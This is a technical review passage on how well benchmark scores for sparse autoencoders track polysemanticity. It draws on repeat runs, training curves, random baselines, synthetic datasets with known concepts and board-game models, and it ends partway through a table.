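Researchers could avoid the problem of width by comparing different kinds of SAE with the same width and about the same rate. Karvonen and colleagues make such comparisons, and some fit the prediction. BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, reconstruct activations better than Matryoshka SAEs. But with 65,000 latents and the usual numbers active, Matryoshka SAEs do better on absorption, SCR, TPP and the RAVEL test of facts about cities and Nobel laureates. On these scores, the SAE with the worse reconstruction looks less polysemantic, as predicted.

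ReLU SAEs, by contrast, have the worst reconstructions of the seven kinds and also the worst scores on absorption, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. These four scores therefore fit the prediction for Matryoshka SAEs but not for ReLU SAEs. This is probably because Matryoshka SAEs trade some accuracy for better-separated concepts, while ReLU SAEs are a weaker design that loses accuracy without separating concepts better. The audit did not include these comparisons because Mencattini and colleagues analysed TopK and ReLU SAEs separately.

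### When would the test be sound?

The test would be sound if every SAE in the collection were as monosemantic as its rate and distortion allowed. Let $P^\star(R,D)$ be the lowest polysemanticity possible within those budgets. For any SAE $\theta$, we can write

$$P(\theta) = P^\star\bigl(R(\theta), D(\theta)\bigr) + s(\theta), \qquad s(\theta) \ge 0 ,$$

where $s$ is the SAE's avoidable polysemanticity. If $s$ is zero for every SAE and they all belong to one class, the theorem applies to each of them directly. In every dominated pair, the first SAE is then at least as polysemantic as the second, so the exact measure has $V=0$. A proxy that put two SAEs in the opposite order would be wrong about that pair, at least if their true values differed.

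The test could still be informative if $s$ were small, or about the same for every SAE. The exact measure violates the prediction for a dominated pair only if the second SAE's avoidable polysemanticity exceeds the first's by more than the gap between their lowest possible values. An earlier experiment with 50 artificial concepts gives some reason to expect a large gap when few latents are allowed to be active. In it, an SAE limited to five active latents blended concepts in every latent, which gave it a much lower error than an SAE built from the true concepts.

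However, ordinary training does nothing to keep $s$ small, because the loss depends only on accuracy and sparsity. Avoidable polysemanticity probably also varies with width, architecture and length of training, the factors that differ within dominated pairs. In the first example with SAEs A and B, the lowest possible value was 0 for both, so all of B's polysemanticity was avoidable.

Mencattini and colleagues came much closer to the right conditions in their experiment with known, artificial concepts. They trained SAEs with different penalties on $P$ and compared the best results at each budget. Nobody can do this for a language model because the penalty requires the concept directions, which are unknown.

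Researchers could penalise the proxy instead, but the test would then be uninformative. If training succeeded in minimising the proxy within each pair of budgets, the proxy would follow the predicted order by the same argument about nested sets, and so would any other score minimised in the same way. To make the test informative, researchers would have to minimise the true polysemanticity, which they can do only if they can already measure it.

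### What evidence remains

The audit is still good evidence that the scores in SAEBench do not all measure the same thing. On TopK SAEs, autointerp violated the predicted order for 88.6% of dominated pairs and sparse probing for 35.1%. If Mencattini and colleagues used the same pairs for both scores, oriented both scores the same way and found no ties, the two scores must order at least 53.5% of the pairs in opposite ways. One of the two scores is wrong about each of those pairs, so at least one score must be wrong on more than a quarter of all the dominated pairs, whether or not the predicted order is right.

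On ReLU SAEs, autointerp disagreed with the prediction for 99.3% of dominated pairs. The score was probably reversed so that higher values meant more polysemanticity. If so, the SAE with the better rate and distortion almost always had the better autointerp score too, and autointerp would have added almost nothing to a choice between the two. It might still help when one SAE has the lower rate and the other the lower distortion, but $V$ does not cover those pairs.

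None of this makes autointerp a good measure of polysemanticity, because its descriptions can omit rare concepts or list several unrelated ones whatever its violation rate is. Chanin likewise bases the case against SCR and TPP on checks other than this test.

Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their theorems identify principles for SAEs when the concepts are known, and do not exactly describe SAEs trained on real activations. They are right that current evaluations are misaligned if they mean that the scores do not follow the predicted direction. But the audit does not show that the scores fail to follow polysemanticity, because the exact measure might not follow that direction on the same SAEs either.

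## What do repeat runs, training curves and random baselines reveal?

Repeat runs, training curves and random baselines show that several popular scores are too noisy to separate similar SAEs, and that some barely distinguish a trained SAE or language model from a partly random one. These checks don't require knowing the true concepts or rely on the order that rate and distortion predict. However, a score can pass all of them without measuring polysemanticity, and some of the failures have explanations that don't count against the score.

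### Five properties of a good proxy

Chanin lists five properties that a proxy for SAE quality should have:

- It should rise with the SAE's true quality on artificial data, where the experimenter knows the concepts.
- It should improve as the SAE trains.
- It should give the same SAE the same score whatever random seed the evaluation uses.
- It should differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates between checkpoints of a single training run.
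- It should rank SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable, such as the number of latents removed.

He defines quality as how well the latents' directions align with meaningful features, which is nearly the opposite of the exact measure $P$. Only the first property requires known concepts. He tested six SAEBench evaluations: autointerp, RAVEL, SCR, TPP, sparse probing and its newer version, sae-probes. He left out absorption because it tests for one particular fault.

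### Scoring the same autoencoder again

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. The seed determines, for example, which latents autointerp samples. The coefficient of variation in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Smallest reliable difference |
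|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

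The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the gap to be significant at the 95% level. If one score has standard deviation $s$, the difference between two independent scores has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. Because $s$ is estimated from only five runs, Chanin multiplies by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives $3.93\,s$. For sparse probing with one latent, this is 3.93 × 0.009, or about 0.035. If single runs of two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.74, the gap is not a good reason to prefer the second.

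TPP is worse when only 10 latents are removed, the setting that Chanin treats as standard. The SAE's mean score was 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the smallest reliable difference is 0.039. This is larger than the score itself, so even the difference between this SAE and one that scored zero would be within the noise.

Averaging several runs reduces the noise. With three runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about $2.3\,s$. (He writes $1.6\,s$, apparently because he used 1.96 again.) The noise also depends on the SAE. SCR with 500 latents removed varied by 27% on an SAE for GPT-2, compared with 6% here.

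A noisy score therefore rules out particular comparisons but not the proxy itself, since averaging over enough runs would remove the noise. A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of the latents would pass a repeatability test if it always gave the same answer. One such function is the value of the seventh latent on a fixed sentence.

### Scores that get worse with training

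Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 checkpoints during training. Two were BatchTopK and two were Matryoshka SAEs, with an average of 50 or 100 active latents. Scores for autointerp, RAVEL disentanglement and both kinds of sparse probing improved during training, but SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents removed got worse for all four SAEs.

SCR at its standard setting of 10 latents also declined for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, the fitted decline was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens after the warm-up period. That is roughly three times the smallest reliable difference on the Gemma Scope SAE.

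Chanin concludes that a score that falls steadily during training must reflect something other than quality. This conclusion is less secure for polysemanticity. The start of training should reduce $P$, because random atoms are almost as polysemantic as possible. But Chanin fitted his trends after the first 100 million tokens, and later training could raise $P$ again, because absorption tends to get worse with longer training.

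The stronger evidence against TPP is that, for all four SAEs, its score rose during training with up to 10 latents removed but fell with 50 or more removed. These trends give opposite answers about whether later checkpoints are better, so at least one must be wrong. Improving with training is weak evidence in a proxy's favour, since reconstruction error also improves with training, and so would a count of training steps.

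### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Chanin used the same four SAEs to test whether scores could tell them apart. For each score, he divided the spread between the SAEs' averages by the typical fluctuation between checkpoints. Reconstruction error (mean squared error) had the highest ratio, 14.2, but an SAE can lower this error by merging concepts. The ratio was between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes and 1.8 for autointerp. RAVEL's cause and isolation scores had ratios of 1.0 or less, so using them to choose the better SAE from a single checkpoint would be close to choosing at random.

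A harder test compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested group sizes each training step sampled, from one to four. Chanin trained each version from three random seeds, then divided the variation in each score into parts due to the version, the seed and fluctuations between checkpoints. If scores were pure noise, the version would account for more than 20% of the variation in fewer than one in a thousand cases.

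Only seven of the 34 scores passed 20%. Three of these measure reconstruction, and a fourth is the share of latents that are ever active. The other three are RAVEL disentanglement, sae-probes with one latent, and sae-probes with five latents. Autointerp reached 16%, and standard sparse probing with one latent reached 5%.

Nine of the 34 scores ranked a different version best for each of the three seeds. Choosing the best version at random would produce this result 38% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 scores, so Chanin treats the count as an illustration and not as separate evidence.

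A score that fails this test can't be used to choose between such similar SAEs, at least with this amount of data. It could still be a good proxy for polysemanticity, because the four versions may be equally polysemantic, in which case even the exact measure would be the same for all of them.

Agreement between scores also depends on how different the SAEs are. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was +0.44 for the first four SAEs but +0.08 for the four similar ones, even after Chanin left out the noisiest scores. Sparse probing scores with one latent and with ten had a correlation of −0.4, although they come from two settings of the same test.

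Researchers therefore cannot treat the scores as interchangeable when comparing small design changes. They also cannot tell from the low agreement which scores are wrong, and with only four SAEs to rank, much of the disagreement could be noise. Even if the scores agreed more closely, they might all be measuring reconstruction quality rather than polysemanticity.

### Language models with random weights

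Another kind of check uses a null model, a version of the network from which researchers have removed whatever the score should detect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns this into a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ randomised copies. If the trained network scores $T$ and copy $b$ scores $T_b$, the p-value is

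$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{1 + B} .$$

If 4 of 99 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, $p$ is 5/100, or 0.05. With five random networks, $p$ can never be lower than 1/6, however large the gap. (A different null in Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses decoy latents, but it tests whether latents are relevant to a task, not whether they are polysemantic.)

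*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs for trained and random versions of the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One random version was the model before any training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers matching the mean and variance of each weight matrix. One of these two kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token), while the other randomised them too.

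They also built a control that should be uninterpretable. It kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time the token appeared, so the model could not detect even a repeated word.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents, then used each description to judge whether the marked words in a passage had activated that latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest Pythia model. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model, so autointerp can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones.

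Examples from random models suggest why their latents score so well. One latent in an untrained model fired on the word "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Another fired on the letters "lat" in a web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. A participant in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued that such single-token latents still appear when the weights are random and are the easiest kind to describe. Bricken and colleagues had found many single-token latents in their experiment with random weights, but could make little sense of the others.

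Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found a difference between trained and random models that autointerp had missed. They used entropy, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and grows as more tokens share it. In trained models the entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and accurate descriptions. In random models the entropy was usually lower, and the latents with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions.

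### Can a random network have monosemantic latents?

A high score for a random network need not be a mistake, because the text already has sparse structure that random weights can preserve. Suppose the activation entering a layer is a sum of concept directions, $\sum_i z_i a_i$. If the layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$, the result is

$$W \sum_i z_i a_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W a_i) .$$

Every concept has the same strength as before but a new direction, $W a_i$. An SAE could find these directions just as it could find the old ones. If one of the concepts is "the token is *trainers*", a latent that points along its new direction is monosemantic, and a good autointerp score for it is accurate.

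Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so the equation covers only part of what a random transformer does. Heap and colleagues therefore passed data through small two-layer random networks. SAEs needed fewer active latents to reconstruct the outputs than to reconstruct the inputs, and reconstructing the outputs was almost as easy when the inputs were pure noise. Random networks may therefore create apparently sparse structure as well as preserve it. But latents from the control scored near chance, which suggests the good descriptions depend on each token having a consistent vector. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

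This result therefore refutes the argument that a high autointerp score shows an SAE has found something the language model learned. Autointerp could still track polysemanticity, because the latents of the random models may be monosemantic. Conversely, a score that separates trained from random models might reflect some effect of training other than a change in polysemanticity. Token entropy, for example, separates them, but a latent with high entropy could represent one abstract concept or several unrelated ones.

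### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random atoms that never change, so training can adjust only the encoder and the biases.
- The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random atoms, and each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
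- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training can adjust only the thresholds at which latents fire and the decoder.

On Gemma 2 2B, the baselines reportedly scored 0.87 on autointerp, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.69 on sparse probing and 0.73 on RAVEL, while the trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. These last two comparisons use different baselines, as the results for BatchTopK SAEs show. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reconstructs.

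| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. But the gaps are small compared with the range of the scores. On the probing test, where guessing gives 0.50, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above guessing and the frozen decoder scored 0.19 above it.

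The RAVEL comparison is informative only for the layer in the table. In the other two layers, the trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. An SAE that cannot separate two facts at all scores 0.5, so the baselines had little room to score lower.

These baselines are also only partly random, because half of each SAE is still trained. Chanin tested an SAE with entirely random weights and about as many active latents as a trained one. It did worse than the trained SAE on all six evaluations, though not always by a large margin. On autointerp, the random SAE scored 0.69, about what answering "no" to every passage would score, and the trained SAE scored 0.79. On sparse probing with five latents, the random SAE scored 0.74 and the trained one 0.86.

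### How polysemantic are the frozen atoms?

The soft-frozen decoder is the most useful baseline for studying polysemanticity because its limit on how far atoms can move sets a minimum for $P$. Each atom must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, so it can move no more than 37 degrees. In Gemma's activations, even the nearest of 100,000 concepts would typically be about 84 degrees from a random start. The atom would then stay at least 47 degrees from every concept, and its squared cosine with the nearest would be at most about 0.46. Its score on the exact measure would therefore be at least 0.54, slightly worse than that of an equal mix of two concepts at right angles.

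Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which by the same calculation raises the minimum to about 0.84. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the scores for sparse probing and RAVEL fell less, from 0.66 to 0.64 and from 0.73 to 0.68. So an SAE can score almost as well on RAVEL as a fully trained one even if every atom is far from every concept.

The soft-frozen and trained SAEs may score so similarly because the scores are insensitive to the directions of the atoms, or because the trained atoms are not much closer to the true concepts. In either case, researchers cannot use these scores as evidence that an SAE's atoms are monosemantic. Korznikov and colleagues suspect, but do not claim to have confirmed, that ordinary training can improve an SAE a lot while moving its atoms very little. After 5% of training, one SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared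 with 0.86 at the end, though most of its atoms were still near their random starting directions.

A latent can fire for a single concept even when its atom is random. The SAE with a frozen decoder has a trained encoder, which may have learned to detect French text even though the latent adds a meaningless vector to the reconstruction. A good autointerp score would accurately reflect when that latent fires. The SAE with a frozen encoder tests the encoder's role, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on autointerp. That threshold is not demanding, since a latent split equally between two concepts can score 0.75 on a balanced test.

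In his other control, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's atoms among its latents, so that each latent added the wrong vector to the reconstruction. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp scores did not change beyond their usual noise, because they depend only on the latents' activity, not the atoms. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero.

The exact measure would not change either, since shuffling leaves the same set of atoms. But replacing the atoms with random vectors would have raised $P$ to about 0.99 and left the three activity-based scores unchanged. Those scores can therefore track $P$ only to the extent that training keeps each latent's atom aligned with what makes that latent fire.

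Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design, with several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap between the new design and the baselines separately for each score. A large gap would show that a score depends on what the SAE has learned, but that could be better reconstruction as easily as cleaner separation of concepts.

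## Can data with known concepts validate a proxy?

Data with known concepts can reveal that a proxy is bad but cannot fully validate it. An experimenter chooses the concept directions and how the concepts co-occur, generates activations from them, trains SAEs on the activations, and checks whether a proxy ranks the SAEs correctly. The experimenter knows the correct ranking because the concepts are known, whereas the list of concepts in real activations is ambiguous. Whether the result applies to a language model depends on how closely the model's concepts resemble the invented ones.

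### An artificial dataset with 16,384 concepts

Many earlier artificial datasets had fewer than ten concepts, all independent of each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to be larger and more realistic. Its standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 concept directions in 768 dimensions. The directions start out random and an optimiser pushes them apart. They still cannot all be at right angles, and a typical direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion concepts would be about as crowded in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

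A program, rather than a neural network, generates the activations. It selects which concepts are present, gives each a random strength, and adds up their directions. The concept frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few concepts are very common and most are rare. The most common concept is present with probability 0.4 and the rarest with probability 0.0005. An activation contains 34 concepts on average.

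Most of the concepts belong to trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A concept can be present only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent never occur together. Each of the 128 trees has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 concepts, for a total of 10,880. The other 5,504 concepts are outside the trees. The program also adds weak random correlations between concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they assume SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well.

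### Two scores for recovering the concepts

Because the true directions are known, researchers can score an SAE against them. The ground-truth mean correlation coefficient (GT-MCC) pairs atoms with concepts one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. With $m$ atoms $d_i$, $n$ concepts $v_\ell$ and the set of pairs $M$, it is

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(m,n)} \sum_{(i,\ell) \in M} \bigl|\cos(d_i, v_\ell)\bigr| .$$

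GT-F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It compares each latent with its best-matching concept. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the concept is present, and recall is the share of the concept's appearances on which the latent fires. The latent's score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} ,$$

and GT-F1 is the average over latents. A latent that fires on every French text and on equally many recipes in other languages has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67. GT-F1 also detects latents that stay off because of absorption, which the exact measure $P$ misses. If "starts with S" is present on 25% of inputs but its latent misses the 5% that contain "short", the recall is 0.8 and the score is 0.89.

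On SynthSAEBench-16k, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on both measures, and their GT-F1 peaked at about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so the activations contained most of the information that the SAEs missed. The scores are much less noisy than those from language models. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso repeated training with five random seeds, the results for most designs barely changed.

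### Testing sparse probing, TPP and SCR

Chanin used SynthSAEBench-16k to test three SAEBench scores: sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect one. The perfect SAE's atoms are the 4,096 most common concept directions, and its latents always take the correct values.

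The test does not include autointerp or RAVEL, two of the most widely used scores. Autointerp requires text for a language model to describe, and RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change. Artificial activations provide neither, so this method cannot validate those scores.

For the other three, Chanin built artificial versions of the SAEBench tasks. Each of the 92 probing tasks is to detect either a single concept or a combination such as "concept 17 and concept 1,098". He included combinations because a label that people use, such as "the letter L", may correspond to separate concepts for the capital and the lowercase letter. For TPP, four concepts with the same parent replace the four professions. For SCR, he trained a classifier on data in which two concepts from different trees always occurred together.

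He also tested probing and TPP on concepts outside the 4,096 most common. An SAE with 4,096 latents probably has no latents for most of these, so a score based on them should not reflect how good the SAE is. The table shows some of the rank correlations between the proxies and the two ground-truth scores across the 35 trained SAEs.

| Score | Concepts tested | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
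|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | one common concept | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | one common concept | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | several common concepts | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | one rare concept | +0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | common concepts | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | rare concepts | +0.42 | −0.03 |
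| TPP, 500 latents removed | common concepts | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | common concepts | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | common concepts | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best. Its correlation with GT-MCC is between about +0.5 and +0.9 on common concepts and close to zero for single rare ones, as it should be. But it stops distinguishing SAEs long before they are perfect. Probes using 16 latents detected single common concepts with more than 99% accuracy on almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

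TPP does badly at its standard setting of 10 latents. Its correlation with GT-MCC is about zero for common concepts and higher for the rare ones that it should ignore. Its correlation with GT-F1 is even worse, at −0.69, so SAEs whose latents fired at the right times tended to get lower TPP scores.

Chanin counts a proxy as successful if it follows either ground-truth score, which is lenient because the two sometimes move in opposite directions. As more latents are allowed to be active, GT-MCC rises or levels off, while GT-F1 falls for four of the five designs. A score that simply rose with the number of active latents would tend to correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. TPP with 500 latents removed and probing with 16 latents on single common concepts both show this pattern. Probing on combinations of common concepts does not, since both of its correlations are clearly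 positive. This result is the best evidence in the table that a proxy measures something about SAE quality.

### A perfect SAE that scores badly

When 10 latents are removed, SCR ranks the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, which no measure of quality should do, even though SCR looks reasonable in the table at that setting. One possible reason is that the perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the concept the test is meant to remove. The other eight or nine latents removed then represent other concepts, and setting them to zero can remove information the classifier uses. An SAE that spread the unwanted concept over ten latents would not have this problem. The same effect could help explain why SCR's correlation with quality turns negative when 50 or more latents are removed.

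The correlation for SCR also varied when Chanin repeated the test on three variants of SynthSAEBench-16k. With 10 latents removed, the correlation with GT-MCC was +0.90 when the strengths of concepts varied more, +0.30 when concepts fired half as often, and −0.10 when they fired one and a half times as often. He concludes that this range is too wide to be sampling noise.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks. If SCR were unrelated to quality, two correlations from five SAEs each would still differ by 1.0 or more about 19% of the time. With three variants, the chance that at least one pair differs by that much is higher. Chanin acknowledges that the difference is partly due to noise in the choice of tasks.

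Sparse probing provides a better-explained example. Its correlation with GT-MCC on single rare concepts was +0.13 when concepts fired half as often as in the standard version, but +0.73 when they fired one and a half times as often. (These figures include the damaged and perfect SAEs.) Chanin's explanation is that a rare concept that fires often enough becomes detectable through latents for other concepts that tend to occur with it. So whether probing ignores the concepts it should ignore depends on the assumed co-occurrence law, and nobody knows that law for a language model.

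### Good recovery is not the same as low polysemanticity

GT-MCC and GT-F1 measure how well an SAE recovers the list of concepts, which is not quite the same as how polysemantic its atoms are. Suppose there are four orthogonal concepts and two SAEs with four latents each. One, the redundant SAE, has two atoms along "in French", two along "is a contract", and none along the other two concepts. In the other, the blended SAE, two atoms mix the first pair of concepts in the proportions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the other two mix the second pair the same way.

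| | Redundant SAE | Blended SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity, $P$ | 0 | 0.36 |
| GT-MCC | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of atoms with a different closest concept | 0.5 | 1 |

The redundant SAE is perfectly monosemantic, but GT-MCC matches each concept with only one atom. It therefore matches the two spare atoms with concepts at right angles to them, which halves the score. The blended SAE gets a higher GT-MCC even though all its atoms are polysemantic. A proxy that ranked these two SAEs correctly by polysemanticity would therefore disagree with GT-MCC. The last row shows uniqueness, another SynthSAEBench score, which would reveal the duplication.

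The relation is closer in the other direction. If an SAE has no more latents than there are concepts, every atom has a partner. Each atom's cosine with its closest concept is at least as large as its cosine with its partner, and the average of squared numbers is never below the square of their average. Therefore

$$P \le 1 - (\text{GT-MCC})^2 .$$

A high GT-MCC guarantees low polysemanticity, but a low GT-MCC may come from polysemantic atoms or from duplicates. For Chanin's trained SAEs, $P$ is by this bound at most 0.38 for the SAE with the highest GT-MCC and at most 0.69 for the one with the lowest. Correlating the proxies with the measure that Mencattini and colleagues define would be a better test, and an easy one, because anyone who knows the concept directions can compute that measure.

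### An index tested on known polysemanticity

The Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index, a score for neurons that Gupta and Kumar introduced in *DPMI* in 2026, has had a more direct test. It differs from the Polysemanticity Index described earlier. It describes each neuron's responses as a mixture of clusters and combines the number of clusters with how different they are, measured by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs. The Dirichlet process is a statistical model that infers the number of clusters from the data, which avoids the problem of earlier scores that always divided a unit's inputs into two or five groups.

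On artificial data with known polysemanticity, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with the true values and did better than seven alternatives. Its AUROC was 0.877, which means a randomly chosen polysemantic neuron would score higher than a randomly chosen monosemantic one about 88% of the time.

Gupta and Kumar then tried the index on a small transformer trained to do modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Networks trained on this task often represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so Fourier analysis, which splits a signal into frequencies, provides an independent account of what each neuron does. The correlation fell to 0.255. With about 500 neurons, even a correlation this weak is highly significant ($p < 10^{-8}$). The square of the correlation is 0.065, so the index accounts for less than 7% of the variation in the neurons' ranks.

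The drop from 0.755 to 0.255 suggests that artificial tests in general can overstate how well a proxy works. The modular-arithmetic transformer is still far simpler than a language model, but it learned its own representation, and that was enough to remove most of the agreement. The drop also weakens Gupta and Kumar's conclusion, based on applying the index to six architectures, that language models are much more polysemantic than vision models. The difference they found is large, but an index that agrees so weakly with the ground truth in a trained network may be picking up some other difference between text and images.

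### Good reconstruction without the right concepts

Artificial data have been most useful for testing reconstruction error, the score that SAE training optimises. Korznikov and colleagues, whose partly random SAEs did well on SAEBench, also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had 3,200 latents with an average of 20 active at a time, matching the data. They counted a concept as recovered if its cosine similarity with any atom was above 0.8.

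When every concept was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the concepts. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 out of 3,200. An ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the concepts. The concepts were therefore recoverable, and the other three designs missed them because of how they were built or trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on active latents for each input leaves less room for alternative solutions.

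The advantage shrank when some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. So the same design can look almost perfect or fail on most concepts, depending only on how often the concepts occur.

This experiment doesn't directly measure polysemanticity either, because it matches each concept to its best atom, while $P$ matches each atom to its best concept. An SAE with ten identical atoms for each common concept would have low recovery and no polysemanticity. The concept directions are also very close together. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical concept has a cosine of about 0.36 with its nearest neighbour, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench-16k.

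Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a clearer case in which better reconstruction came with worse recovery. A Matching Pursuit SAE chooses its latents one at a time, picking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. On SynthSAEBench-16k, it had the best reconstructions of the five designs but poor GT-MCC and GT-F1. When the researchers put the same number of concepts into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its recovery got worse, apparently because it used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. In a language model, where the concepts are unknown, they would have seen only the improvement in reconstruction.

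### Words with two meanings

Some tests use a real language model and take the known concepts from labels on its inputs. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of sentences that share a word with several meanings. For example, "space" refers to outer space in one sentence and to a gap between teeth in another. Half of the 1,112 pairs use the word in the same sense and half in different senses. The test checks which latent is most active on the word in each sentence. It should be the same latent if the word has the same meaning in both sentences, and a different one if the meaning differs.

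For a public SAE on GPT-2 small, the strongest latent was the same in 94% of the pairs with the same meaning, but also in about 62% of those with different meanings. For a public SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 74% and about 70%, so comparing the strongest latents distinguished the two kinds of pairs with an overall accuracy of 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The choice of summary score matters a lot. If an SAE's strongest latent were random, it would almost always differ between two meanings, so the SAE would get nearly perfect specificity (the share of different-meaning pairs that it separates). Minegishi and colleagues warn about this and recommend accuracy or F1 instead. But an SAE in which the same latent was always the strongest would separate no meanings and still get an F1 of 0.67, higher than the Gemma SAE's 0.60.

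Their main finding on SAE design was that ReLU SAEs had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers had introduced the last two to improve the balance between reconstruction and sparsity. This comparison may not apply to ordinary TopK SAEs, because the ones they tested had 96 to 384 active latents per token, more than many public SAEs.

A low score on this test doesn't necessarily indicate polysemanticity. Minegishi and colleagues point out that the strongest latent may represent something unrelated to the word's meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that it may also detect the word itself, which is a single property of the text. The labels give the word's meaning in each sentence, but they don't show whether the language model has separate concepts for the two meanings at that layer.

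### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a longer list of concepts. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used small language models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello. These models keep track of the board, so there is good reason to think they represent facts such as "there is a knight on f3". For chess, 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 such facts.

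The researchers scored each SAE in two ways. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each fact, averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction measures how much of the board the latents recover together, using only latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a fact.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
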